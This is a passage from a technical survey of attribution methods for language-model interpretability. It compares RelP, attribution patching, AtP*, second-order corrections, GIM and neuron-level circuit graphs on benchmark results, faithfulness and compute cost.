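| −10 | −2.814 | −0.028 | −2.814 |
| 0 | −1.407 | −0.014 | −1.407 |
| 5 | −0.020 | −0.007 | −0.704 |

In the first two rows, RelP is exact and attribution patching misses nearly all of the effect. Replacing 10 with −10 doesn't change the vector's length, so the frozen denominator is still correct. Replacing 10 with 0 makes the output zero whatever the denominator. In the last row, the vector gets shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and the output hardly changes. RelP keeps the denominator frozen, so its estimate of the effect is about 34 times too large.

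RelP also doesn't solve saturation in activation functions. If a patch changes the input of a SiLU neuron from −4 to 4, the neuron's output rises by about 4. Attribution patching estimates a change of −0.42, and RelP estimates +0.14. RelP gets the sign right but greatly underestimates the change, because its coefficient is computed on the original prompt, where the neuron is almost inactive.

### The RelP study

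Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the two estimates with activation patching on indirect object identification, a standard test. Given a prompt like "After Tom and Anna went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", the model should answer "Anna". A second prompt swaps the two names, so the right answer becomes "Tom". They used 100 such pairs and measured the difference between the two names' logits. They patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs in eight models. The table shows the Pearson correlation of each estimate with activation patching.

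| | MLP: attribution patching | MLP: RelP | Attention: attribution patching | Attention: RelP | Residual stream: attribution patching | Residual stream: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
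| Pythia 410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP was closer to activation patching than attribution patching was in 23 of the 24 comparisons, the exception being attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. In the best-known result, for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP scored 0.956 and attribution patching 0.006. This is an extreme case, since attribution patching typically scored about 0.5 on MLP outputs. On attention outputs, attribution patching was already close to activation patching in six of the eight models, and RelP gained at most 0.03 in each.

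The results for Qwen2 7B, the largest model in the study, are much weaker. RelP still beat attribution patching there, but its correlation with the true effects was 0.622, so its scores account for only about 39% of the variation in those effects. In all three model families tested at more than one size, RelP's correlations for the residual stream and MLP outputs were lower in the largest model than in the smallest. A single 7B model isn't enough to establish whether size is the cause, but the trend is a reason not to assume that the GPT-2 results hold for much larger models.

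Pearson correlation is also a lenient measure, because it would still be 1 if RelP estimated every effect at twice its actual size, and a few components with very large effects can dominate it. A high value shows that RelP finds the important components in this task, but its estimates of individual effect sizes may still be wrong.

In the experiment, RelP passed gradients through the attention weights in the ordinary way and applied the half rule only in Qwen2 and Gemma 2, which have gated MLPs. The whole improvement in GPT-2 and Pythia therefore came from freezing the normalisation factors and part of each activation function. The study did not test these two changes separately. Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small did not make attribution patching more accurate, so the activation functions may matter more than they seem to.

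The choice of prompts probably also helped. Swapping two names should replace an activation with one of similar length, as in the first row of the worked example, where freezing the denominator does no harm. The same rule could do worse in tests that delete components, because deletion changes the length of the residual stream.

A second experiment compared RelP with integrated gradients on subject–verb agreement in Pythia 70M. The components were features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations into a large set of features that are rarely active. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built circuits from 300 sentences and tested them on 100 others. If $m(C)$ is the output score when only circuit $C$ works normally and everything outside it has its average activation, their measure of faithfulness is

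$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten integration steps.

### Correcting the gradient's errors

Kramár and colleagues proposed an earlier fix for attribution patching, AtP*, in 2024. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), it addresses errors that can arise when a patch moves an activation into a region where a nonlinearity behaves differently, or when effects of opposite sign cancel. AtP* changes how the backward pass handles the softmax and suppresses some gradient contributions. Zhang and Wang reimplemented it for Pythia 410M, where it lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads, but only from 35.2% to 33.8% for MLP neurons patched before their activation function.

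Zhang and Wang's own repair adds the next term of the Taylor expansion. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the activation, the estimate becomes

$$\delta^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial a} + \tfrac{1}{2} \, \delta^\top H \delta$$

Differentiating the gradient once more in the direction $\delta$ gives the product $H\delta$ without building $H$, and requires one extra backward pass. On Pythia 410M the corrected estimate took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 for attribution patching.

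The second derivatives must cover the whole network after the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that this network-level curvature was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the component's own activation function and was almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimate with only the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%.

For large patches, they divide the path from $a$ to $a'$ into several steps and apply a correction at each one. In the normalisation example, changing $x_1$ from 10 to 0 lowers the output by 1.407. A single correction gives an estimate of only −0.035, because the curve is nearly flat at the starting point. Five steps give −0.66, which is much closer but still less than half of the true effect.

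Their main test measured the error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of all the true effects:

| | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

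The correction works very well on the name task in Llama 3.1 8B but barely helps with factual recall, where errors of about half the range remain. On Pythia 410M, a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. Integrated gradients, applied to each head separately, is about as accurate as the five-step version in most of the smaller models. On Llama 3.1 8B it would need 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which Zhang and Wang estimate would take about 25 GPU-days per task.

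The second-order term can also help identify unreliable first-order estimates. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate and flag components where the ratio exceeds 0.3. In GPT-2 Small, one head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest effect on the name task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th and underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The head's ratio was 1.32, and the second-order correction raised its rank to 12th. Across Pythia 410M, the threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Zhang and Wang leave RelP out of their comparison because it works at a different granularity, so it is unclear whether RelP or the second-order correction is more accurate.

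A third approach is to measure some effects exactly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observe that on a given prompt the errors of many components have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small representative sample of neurons and adds the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate. It uses the remaining measurements to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 measurements per layer of Qwen3 32B, about 1% of the neurons, the remaining error was 0.7% to 1.1% of the total effect, which was 14% to 18% lower than when they used the same computing time only to check the largest estimates.

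The evidence includes a much larger model than the RelP study tested, but it covers only three MLP layers and short, controlled tasks. Reusing corrections from earlier prompts was less reliable. On factual completion, it reduced the error of the average effects by at least 75% in two models, but on the name task it raised the error by 52% in one of them. The method does not require ordinary gradients as a starting point, so it could presumably correct RelP as well.

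### When exact patching misleads

These repairs are meant to reproduce activation patching, but its results depend on its setup. In the normalisation example, the same component has an effect of −2.814, −1.407 or −0.020, depending on the replacement. The choice of replacement also affects how accurate an approximation appears. For attention heads in Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching had a median error of 7.4% when they replaced one token at random, 16.1% when they took activations from another prompt, and 18.3% when they set activations to zero. A correlation with activation patching therefore applies only to the kind of replacement and the output score used to measure it.

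Other parts of the model can also compensate for a patch. Backup heads and normalisation do this, as described earlier, and Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, identify a third source of compensation within attention. Suppose a head has attention logits of 5, 5 and 0 for three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 0.997. If we set the first logit to 0, the softmax moves the weight to the second token, which carries the same information, and the output falls by only 0.003. The same happens if we set only the second logit to 0. Setting both to 0 lowers the output by 0.33, 50 times the sum of the separate effects.

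Activation patching would call each of these logits unimportant, and the gradient makes the same mistake. If $s_k$ is the attention weight of token $k$ and $g_k$ is the output's rate of change with respect to that weight, the gradient for attention logit $z_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k (g_j - g_k)$$

When all the tokens with substantial weight make the same contribution, every term is close to zero. AttnLRP uses this softmax derivative, as did RelP in the name experiment, so both can miss such logits. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset.

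Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), computes the softmax gradient at a higher temperature, which makes the attention weights more even. At a temperature of 2, the third token's weight in the example rises from 0.3% to 3.9%, and the gradient becomes several times larger. GIM also freezes the normalisation factors and applies the half rule to attention and gated MLPs, so it closely resembles AttnLRP.

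The two borrowed rules seem to contribute most to the method's score. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn and measured how far the model's prediction fell after they erased the highest-scoring tokens. For Llama 3.2 1B on yes-or-no questions, the full method scored 0.69. Removing frozen normalisation lowered the score to 0.36 and removing the half rule lowered it to 0.45, but removing the temperature change lowered it only to 0.68. Results on the other Llama model in this test were similar.

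GIM estimates the effect of changing several interacting attention logits together, so it should not be expected to match the effect of patching a single component. Zhang and Wang found that it matched single-component patches less closely than attribution patching did on 12 of 13 tasks. On the name task in Llama 3.1 8B, its error was 30.6%, compared with 19.8% for attribution patching. In their smaller test on Pythia 410M, which seems to have covered all heads rather than only the five most important, GIM did better than both attribution patching and AtP*. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the right target depends on the causal question, and that their method assumes all the interacting logits will change.

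### Results on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests whether a method can find a circuit that behaves like the whole model. The method ranks the connections between attention heads and MLPs. The tester keeps a proportion $k$ of them, gives the rest their values from a contrasting prompt, and computes the faithfulness $F(C_k)$ of the resulting circuit. The benchmark then combines the results for all circuit sizes in two ways:

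$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(C_k) \, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(C_k)| \, dk$$

Higher CPR and lower CMD are better. Arora and colleagues report CMD for RelP on Llama 3.1 in their study of neuron circuits. Their version of RelP freezes the attention weights, unlike the version in the name experiment. The main competing methods are edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies attribution patching to connections, and EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

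| CMD | Names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

RelP ties with EAP in the benchmark table, although Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best-performing attribution method. The rounded scores give EAP a slight lead, 0.080 to 0.084. RelP wins outright only on ARC Challenge, the harder of two sets of school science questions. The RelP row also shows the best of several variants, which may slightly overstate its performance.

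So the large advantage that RelP had in the name experiment disappears here. One reason may be that CMD depends only on the order in which connections enter the circuit, not on how accurate each score is. Circuits with more than a tenth of the connections also make up 90% of the CMD integral, so the benchmark gives little information about the small circuits that a person could inspect.

GIM and the second-order correction have newer results, mostly on CPR. The table combines Edin and colleagues' scores for GIM with Zhang and Wang's scores for the other two methods. Both papers tested EAP-IG, and their scores for it differ by less than 0.1 in each of these settings.

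| CPR | EAP-IG | Second-order, five steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 1.83 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, names | 1.64 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 1.15 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Gemma 2 2B, names | 3.29 | 2.15 | 3.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, multiple choice | 1.58 | 1.97 | 2.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 1.60 | 1.94 | 2.36 |

GIM has the highest CPR even though it estimates the effects of single components poorly. A high CPR shows that a method separates helpful components from harmful ones. A CPR above 1 means that the circuits outperform the full model on average, which they can do by leaving out components that make the correct answer less likely. CMD is more relevant to an auditor who wants to know how the full model behaves, and GIM's CMD was only comparable to EAP-IG's. RelP's average CMD on Llama 3.1 was also close to EAP-IG's, so these results give no clear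 reason to prefer either GIM or RelP.

RelP and EAP-IG can find different circuits even when their benchmark scores are similar. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied both methods to six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The two methods' scores for the same components had an average rank correlation of 0.36. For the same task, their circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, meaning that 23% of the components in either circuit were in both. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so switching from EAP-IG to RelP changed a circuit more than switching to another task did.

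Li and Subramani also removed each circuit and measured the loss of accuracy. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With RelP the difference was 5.4 points, which is better but still small for a circuit that should explain one specific task. Whole attention heads and MLPs may be too coarse as units, since most tasks use many of the same ones.

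## Tracing circuits through individual neurons

If whole attention heads and MLPs are too coarse, a circuit can consist of the neurons inside the MLPs. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 at every token position, which is too many to patch one at a time. RelP scores them all in one backward pass. Arora and colleagues took this approach in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and also computed the connections between neurons, which turns the scores into a graph.

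### From scores to a graph

The graph describes a replacement model, which is the original model with its nonlinear parts frozen at their values for one prompt. Arora and colleagues freeze the attention weights, as in CP-LRP, and handle normalisation and gated MLPs with the stop-gradient rules described earlier.

To build the graph, the analyst first chooses an output $m$ to explain. Arora and colleagues use the sum of the five highest next-token logits. A backward pass through the replacement model then gives each neuron's relevance, which is its activation $v$ times the gradient of $m$. The analyst keeps only the neurons above a threshold, here 0.5% of the total:

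$$v \, \frac{\partial m}{\partial v} \geq 0.005 \, m$$

Finally, the analyst computes the edges between the remaining neurons. An edge from a source neuron $s$ to a target neuron $t$ shows how much of the target's activation came from the source:

$$E_{s \to t} = v_s \, \frac{\partial v_t}{\partial v_s}$$

The value of this derivative depends on which paths it includes. A source can affect a target directly, through the residual stream and the attention heads, or indirectly, by changing neurons in the layers between them. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 2, and in the replacement model $B = 3A = 6$, $C = A + \tfrac{1}{2}B = 5$ and $m = 2C = 10$. The direct effect of A on C leaves out the path through B, and the total effect includes it:

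| Edge into C | direct effect | total effect |
|---|---|---|
| from A | 2 | 5 |
| from B | 3 | 3 |
| sum | 5 | 8 |

The direct effects add up to C's activation, while the total effects exceed it because they count the path through B twice. Arora and colleagues therefore use direct effects for their edges. They compute these effects by blocking the gradient at every MLP between the two neurons. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, does the same.

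An edge can be large without mattering to the output, so Arora and colleagues also scale it by the target's relevance $R_t$:

$$\text{Flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{E_{s \to t}}{v_t} \, R_t$$

In the example, C has a relevance of 10, of which 4 flows to A and 6 to B. This split follows LRP's basic proportional rule, applied between neurons that may be many layers apart.

A neuron's relevance, unlike an edge's, includes indirect paths. A, B and C have relevances of 10, 6 and 10, which add up to 26 although the output is 10. The relevances of neurons in different layers therefore overlap, so an analyst cannot add them up to find how much of the output a circuit explains.

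One backward pass from a target neuron gives all the edges into it, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains for a related type of graph. Building the full graph therefore takes one pass for the scores and about one more for each neuron kept in the graph.

### About 200 neurons for verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested the method on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and "has" to "have" after "The secretary near the cars". For each of four sentence templates, they ranked the neurons using 300 such pairs and tested the highest-ranked neurons on 40 other pairs. The output score was the difference between the logits of the two verb forms.

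They ran the tests on the original model, so a flaw in the replacement model could not hide itself. They measured faithfulness with $F(C)$ from the previous section, using mean ablation, which sets every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation. Completeness reverses the test by ablating the circuit $C$ and leaving the other neurons, $\overline{C}$, to work normally:

$$\text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

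Despite the name, a lower completeness score is better. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, meaning that the behaviour survives with the circuit alone and disappears without it. Measuring completeness helps detect backup mechanisms that the circuit leaves out.

Circuits found with RelP needed about 200 neurons to reach near-perfect scores on both measures. Integrated gradients needed larger circuits and ten backward passes, compared with one for RelP.

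However, much of the improvement over earlier neuron circuits came from the choice of unit. Earlier studies often used the entries of the MLP's output vector as "neurons". Arora and colleagues instead used the activations just before the MLP's last matrix. This change alone made the circuits found with integrated gradients about 100 times smaller. They attribute the reduction to the activation function, which acts on each of these values separately and so makes the model more likely to learn a separate role for each. The last matrix then mixes the values together.

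RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. It only slightly improved circuits made from those features, and it did not improve circuits made from residual stream features. Its advantage over integrated gradients is therefore clearest for neurons.

Arora and colleagues also found smaller neuron circuits with RelP than with integrated gradients when they ranked the neurons without the contrasting sentences. This setup is closer to an auditor's situation, although the output score still compared two known verb forms.

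The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. The tests ablated only MLP neurons, so all the attention heads kept working, including those that carry information from the subject to the verb.

The results for edges are less encouraging. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections. Direct effects gave better circuits than total effects or integrated gradients, but it took about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. That is too many for a person to inspect, although 200 neurons would be manageable. The paper reports the 100,000 edges as 10% of the candidates, but they would be at least 20% if there are at most 500,000.

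### Dallas, Texas and Austin

A graph should be most useful when a model reaches an answer in several steps. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered them. The model might produce "Austin" by first identifying the state as Texas, or by using a learned direct association between Dallas and Austin.

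For the Dallas question, the 0.5% threshold left 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues had already excluded 12 others that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. These neurons are always active and provide little information about a particular question, but their relevance was high enough to pass the threshold. Excluding them makes the graph easier to read but less complete.

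Arora and colleagues picked 23 of the 257 neurons by hand because they had meaningful descriptions, which an earlier project had generated with a language model. They sorted the 23 neurons into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had reported the same groups for a different model, using learned features instead of neurons. The agreement is encouraging but not independent, since Arora and colleagues knew which groups to look for.

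The steering checks are stronger evidence. The researchers multiplied one group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 and recorded the model's new top answer. Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name another state's capital, as expected if those neurons represent the intermediate step. Steering changed the top answer for every group except "state", so that group's role remains unconfirmed. The researchers chose the multiplier separately for each group, and a large multiplier can push a neuron far outside its normal range. The checks therefore show that these neurons can control the answer, but not how much each contributes under normal conditions.

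One "say a capital" neuron had a consistent effect beyond the Dallas question. Arora and colleagues varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on all 50 questions. For most questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

Researchers who choose neurons by their descriptions can also miss important ones. In a second case study, the model correctly added all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit of the sum, Arora and colleagues found a neuron whose relevance separated sums ending in that digit from other sums very well or almost perfectly. These neurons' descriptions generally did not mention the digit. The description of one neuron for sums ending in 7, for example, was about the format of years in texts on US presidents. The researchers found this neuron only because they already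 knew the answers and could search for neurons whose relevance matched them.

### Learned features instead of neurons

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes their role on a given prompt hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), the methods paper behind Anthropic's attribution graphs, replaces neurons with learned features. These features belong to a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate the model's MLPs with few of its features active at once. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The paper's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

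When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer model with features, the model's top next token matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts. So for each prompt they study, they add error terms equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the features' output. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation factors. The resulting replacement model gives exactly the original output for that prompt.

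| | Neuron graphs | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Units | MLP neurons | learned features |
| Normalisation | frozen | frozen |
| Attention weights | frozen | frozen |
| MLP | frozen $\sigma$ and half rule | features plus error terms |
| Ranking of units | signed relevance | sizes of all paths to the output |
| Extra training | none | a transcoder for each model |

Both methods therefore use CP-LRP's normalisation and attention rules. They also define an edge as the source's activation times a derivative in the replacement model, with gradients blocked at the MLPs in between. In an attribution graph, the edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation function, so conservation holds for each feature. Attribution graphs have no counterpart to the half rule or the identity rule, because the features replace the gated computation that those rules handle.

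The two methods also rank their units differently. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges into each unit so that they add up to 1, and sum the strengths of all paths to the output. Positive and negative paths can cancel in RelP but not in this calculation. A feature that strongly supports an answer through one path and opposes it through another would rank highly in an attribution graph but could have a relevance near zero in RelP.

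Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first on the second. When they made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but they diverged over subsequent layers, especially in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation factors cause this divergence. Neuron graphs freeze the same factors, so they may have the same weakness.

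Researchers still disagree about whether learned features are worth the additional training. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did much better than neurons on their measures of interpretability and graph quality. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison selected neurons by activation size rather than attribution. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used RelP to build neuron graphs for 30 prompts and measured the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that a graph traces back to the input without passing through error terms. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but another type of transcoder did not.

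A graph that includes every neuron has a replacement score of 1, because nothing is approximated. A graph built from transcoders can score lower, and the transcoders' errors can hide what an auditor most wants to see. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

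*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also traced distress in Gemma 3 27B, using neurons affected by a vector added to the model's activations. A language model then selected those related to apology and distress. The resulting graph shows that such neurons are present, but because they were selected this way, it can't be used to judge whether they were the main cause.

### What frozen attention leaves out

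Like CP-LRP, neither kind of graph explains why a head attended to a particular token. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", after which Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not how the model found that word. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

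*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to break down attention logits by feature. If the query and the key are each a sum of features, their attention logit is a sum over pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key. Suppose a head's attention logit for the right option in a multiple-choice question is 7. Of this, 4 might come from a "multiple choice" feature in the query paired with a "correct answer" feature in the key, 2 from a constant part of the query paired with the same key feature, and 1 from pairs that involve neither feature.

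AttnLRP instead gives the query and the key separate scores. In this example, it would assign three sevenths of the logit's relevance to "correct answer" and two sevenths to "multiple choice". The list of pairs also shows that the two features work together, and that the head favours correct answers even without the "multiple choice" feature. However, the number of pairs grows with the product of the number of features on each side.

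For the Aunt Sally text, Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads matched features for names of aunts and uncles at both positions. When they removed that feature from these heads' keys, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". This required intervening on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. Freezing the attention of the other heads cut that number by more than half, which suggests that they normally compensate.

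The method of Kamath and colleagues also shows which heads carry each edge. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially between distant layers, so they use sparse autoencoder features at every layer and compute edges only between neighbouring layers. This keeps the number of routes manageable, but the effects through MLPs are no longer linear, so those attributions may hold only for very small changes. The method explains attention logits but not the competition between tokens in the softmax. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides attention logits among features in a different way and measures how much of each logit remains unexplained.

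### Proposing neurons, then testing them

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) use RelP only to propose neurons and rely on interventions to decide whether those neurons matter. They studied verb agreement in Pythia 1B with sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is". Their output score $G$ is the log probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. It averages 3.48 on the original sentences and −3.48 when the subject is switched between singular and plural.

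Their two tests resemble the two directions of patching. Necessity measures how much of the score disappears when they set a set of components to its average activations. Sufficiency measures how far the score moves toward the other verb when they copy in the activations from the sentence with the other subject:

$$\text{Nec} = \frac{G - G_{\text{average}}}{G}, \qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G - G_{\text{other}}}$$

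Here $G_{\text{other}}$ is the score of −3.48 for the other sentence. The final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, and the head carries the information to the position before the verb, where the other eight act. Averaging the circuit lowered the score to 0.76, and swapping it changed the score to −2.29:

| | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
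| Head alone | 67% | 68% |
| Head and 18 neurons | 78% | 83% |
| Head and all neurons in the layers studied | 83% | 88% |

The circuit performs almost as well as the last row with about one six-thousandth of the neurons. But the head alone accounts for most of this performance, and Yao and colleagues found that head by direct intervention, not with RelP. A separate test gives better evidence for the ranking of neurons. Adding the 1,024 highest-ranked neurons to the relevant heads improved both necessity and sufficiency, and the top 16 accounted for 52% of the gain in necessity and 65% of the gain in sufficiency.

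Yao and colleagues arrived at the 18 neurons by manually adding a few candidates from another method to RelP's selection, which made 21, and then removing the three that mattered least. All 18 were among RelP's top 35, whether the scores used direct or total effects, and also among the top 35 for integrated gradients. The choice between direct and total effects matters more further down the list, since the two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024.

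The interventions also showed that five of the eight neurons before the verb work against the correct answer, lowering the score. Averaging all five raised it by about 25%. An analyst who kept only neurons with positive relevance would have missed them.

On 80 sentences based on Wikipedia text, the circuit was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient, so it is not limited to the templates. But adding one adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", reduced its sufficiency from 83% to 42%. Yao and colleagues suspect that the last eight neurons work only when the verb directly follows a noun phrase.

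The circuit also changed during training while the behaviour stayed nearly the same. Early on, at step 2,000, the model chose the right verbs for 99% of the sentence pairs, and reaching 50% on both measures took about 555 of the top-ranked subject neurons. At the end of training, accuracy was 95% and 31 neurons were enough. The main attention head had changed too, so a circuit found in one version of a model may not describe a later version that behaves the same way.

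## Cost, mixture-of-experts models and the largest tests

An auditor may have to repeat an analysis for many prompts, and for each version of a model because a circuit can change between versions. Whether this is practical depends on how much compute each run takes.

### One attribution against a thousand removals

Leave-one-out needs 1,001 forward passes to score every token in a 1,000-token prompt, and You and colleagues call it computationally prohibitive. LRP needs one forward pass and one backward pass. In training, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass because it computes gradients for the weights as well as the activations. LRP uses only the activation gradients, so its backward pass takes about as much computation as its forward pass if the analyst switches off the weight gradients.

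A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter and token, or $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations for a model with 70 billion parameters and an input of 1,000 tokens. LRP needs about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations, and leave-one-out needs about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$, which is 500 times as many as LRP.

Achtibat and colleagues describe the computation LRP needs as constant because they measure it in forward passes, but a forward pass itself takes more computation as the model or the prompt grows. The same attribution takes ten times as much computation in a 70B model as in a 7B model. Doubling the prompt's length at least doubles the computation for LRP and at least quadruples it for leave-one-out, which then needs twice as many passes, each taking at least twice as much computation.

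The advantage also depends on what the analyst wants to know. The table counts passes for the same 1,000-token prompt:

| Scores wanted | LRP | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| every prompt token, for one predicted token | 2 | 1,001 |
| every prompt token, for each of 200 answer tokens | 201 | 1,001 |
| ten paragraphs, for one predicted token | 2 | 11 |
| every MLP neuron at one position in Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 458,753 |

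In the second row, one forward pass over the prompt and the answer gives the scores of all 200 answer tokens, so leave-one-out needs no extra passes. LRP needs 200 backward passes to explain each answer token separately. It can also explain the sum of their logits in one pass, as Achtibat and colleagues did for Mixtral's answers. This gives the sum of the 200 heatmaps, which no longer shows which part of the prompt led to which part of the answer.

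Leave-one-out can also be made faster. In a left-to-right model, removing a token doesn't change the results at earlier positions, so reusing them roughly halves the computation. The removals are independent, so an analyst with many machines can run them in parallel.

### Memory

LRP is fast but needs more memory, because its backward pass reuses the activations from each layer. A forward pass on its own can discard a layer's activations once the next layer has used them. *Chronicals* (2026), which describes software for fine-tuning language models, lists what each layer has to keep: the attention logits and weights, the attention output, the activations inside the MLP and the input from the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, each gated MLP produces three vectors of 14,336 numbers per token. With 4,096 tokens and two bytes per number, these vectors alone take about 11 GB across the 32 layers.

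Checkpointing reduces this. The program saves the activations only at every $k$-th layer and recomputes the others, one group of $k$ layers at a time, during the backward pass. In a model with $L$ layers, it has to hold about

$$M(k) = \frac{L}{k} + k$$

layers' worth of activations, the first term for the saved layers and the second for the group it is recomputing. The minimum is at $k = \sqrt{L}$, where $M = 2\sqrt{L}$. A model with 64 layers then needs memory for 16 layers instead of 64, and one with four times as many layers needs only twice as much. Achtibat and colleagues write at one point that memory grows logarithmically with depth, but their own table gives the square root.

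This requires a second forward pass, so one attribution takes about three passes instead of two. *Chronicals* reports that in training it adds about 20% more computation and reduces memory use by a factor of two to three.

Achtibat and colleagues benchmarked single attributions with Llama 2 13B and 70B, for contexts of 32 to 4,096 tokens, on a machine with four 40 GB A100 GPUs. A perturbation method whose compute grows with the number of tokens ran on the 70B model at the full 4,096 tokens, but AttnLRP needed more than the machine's 160 GB of memory, even with checkpointing. The model's 70 billion parameters take 140 GB at two bytes each, which left only 20 GB for everything else, so the failure reflects the machine's limited memory and doesn't show that LRP stops working at that size.

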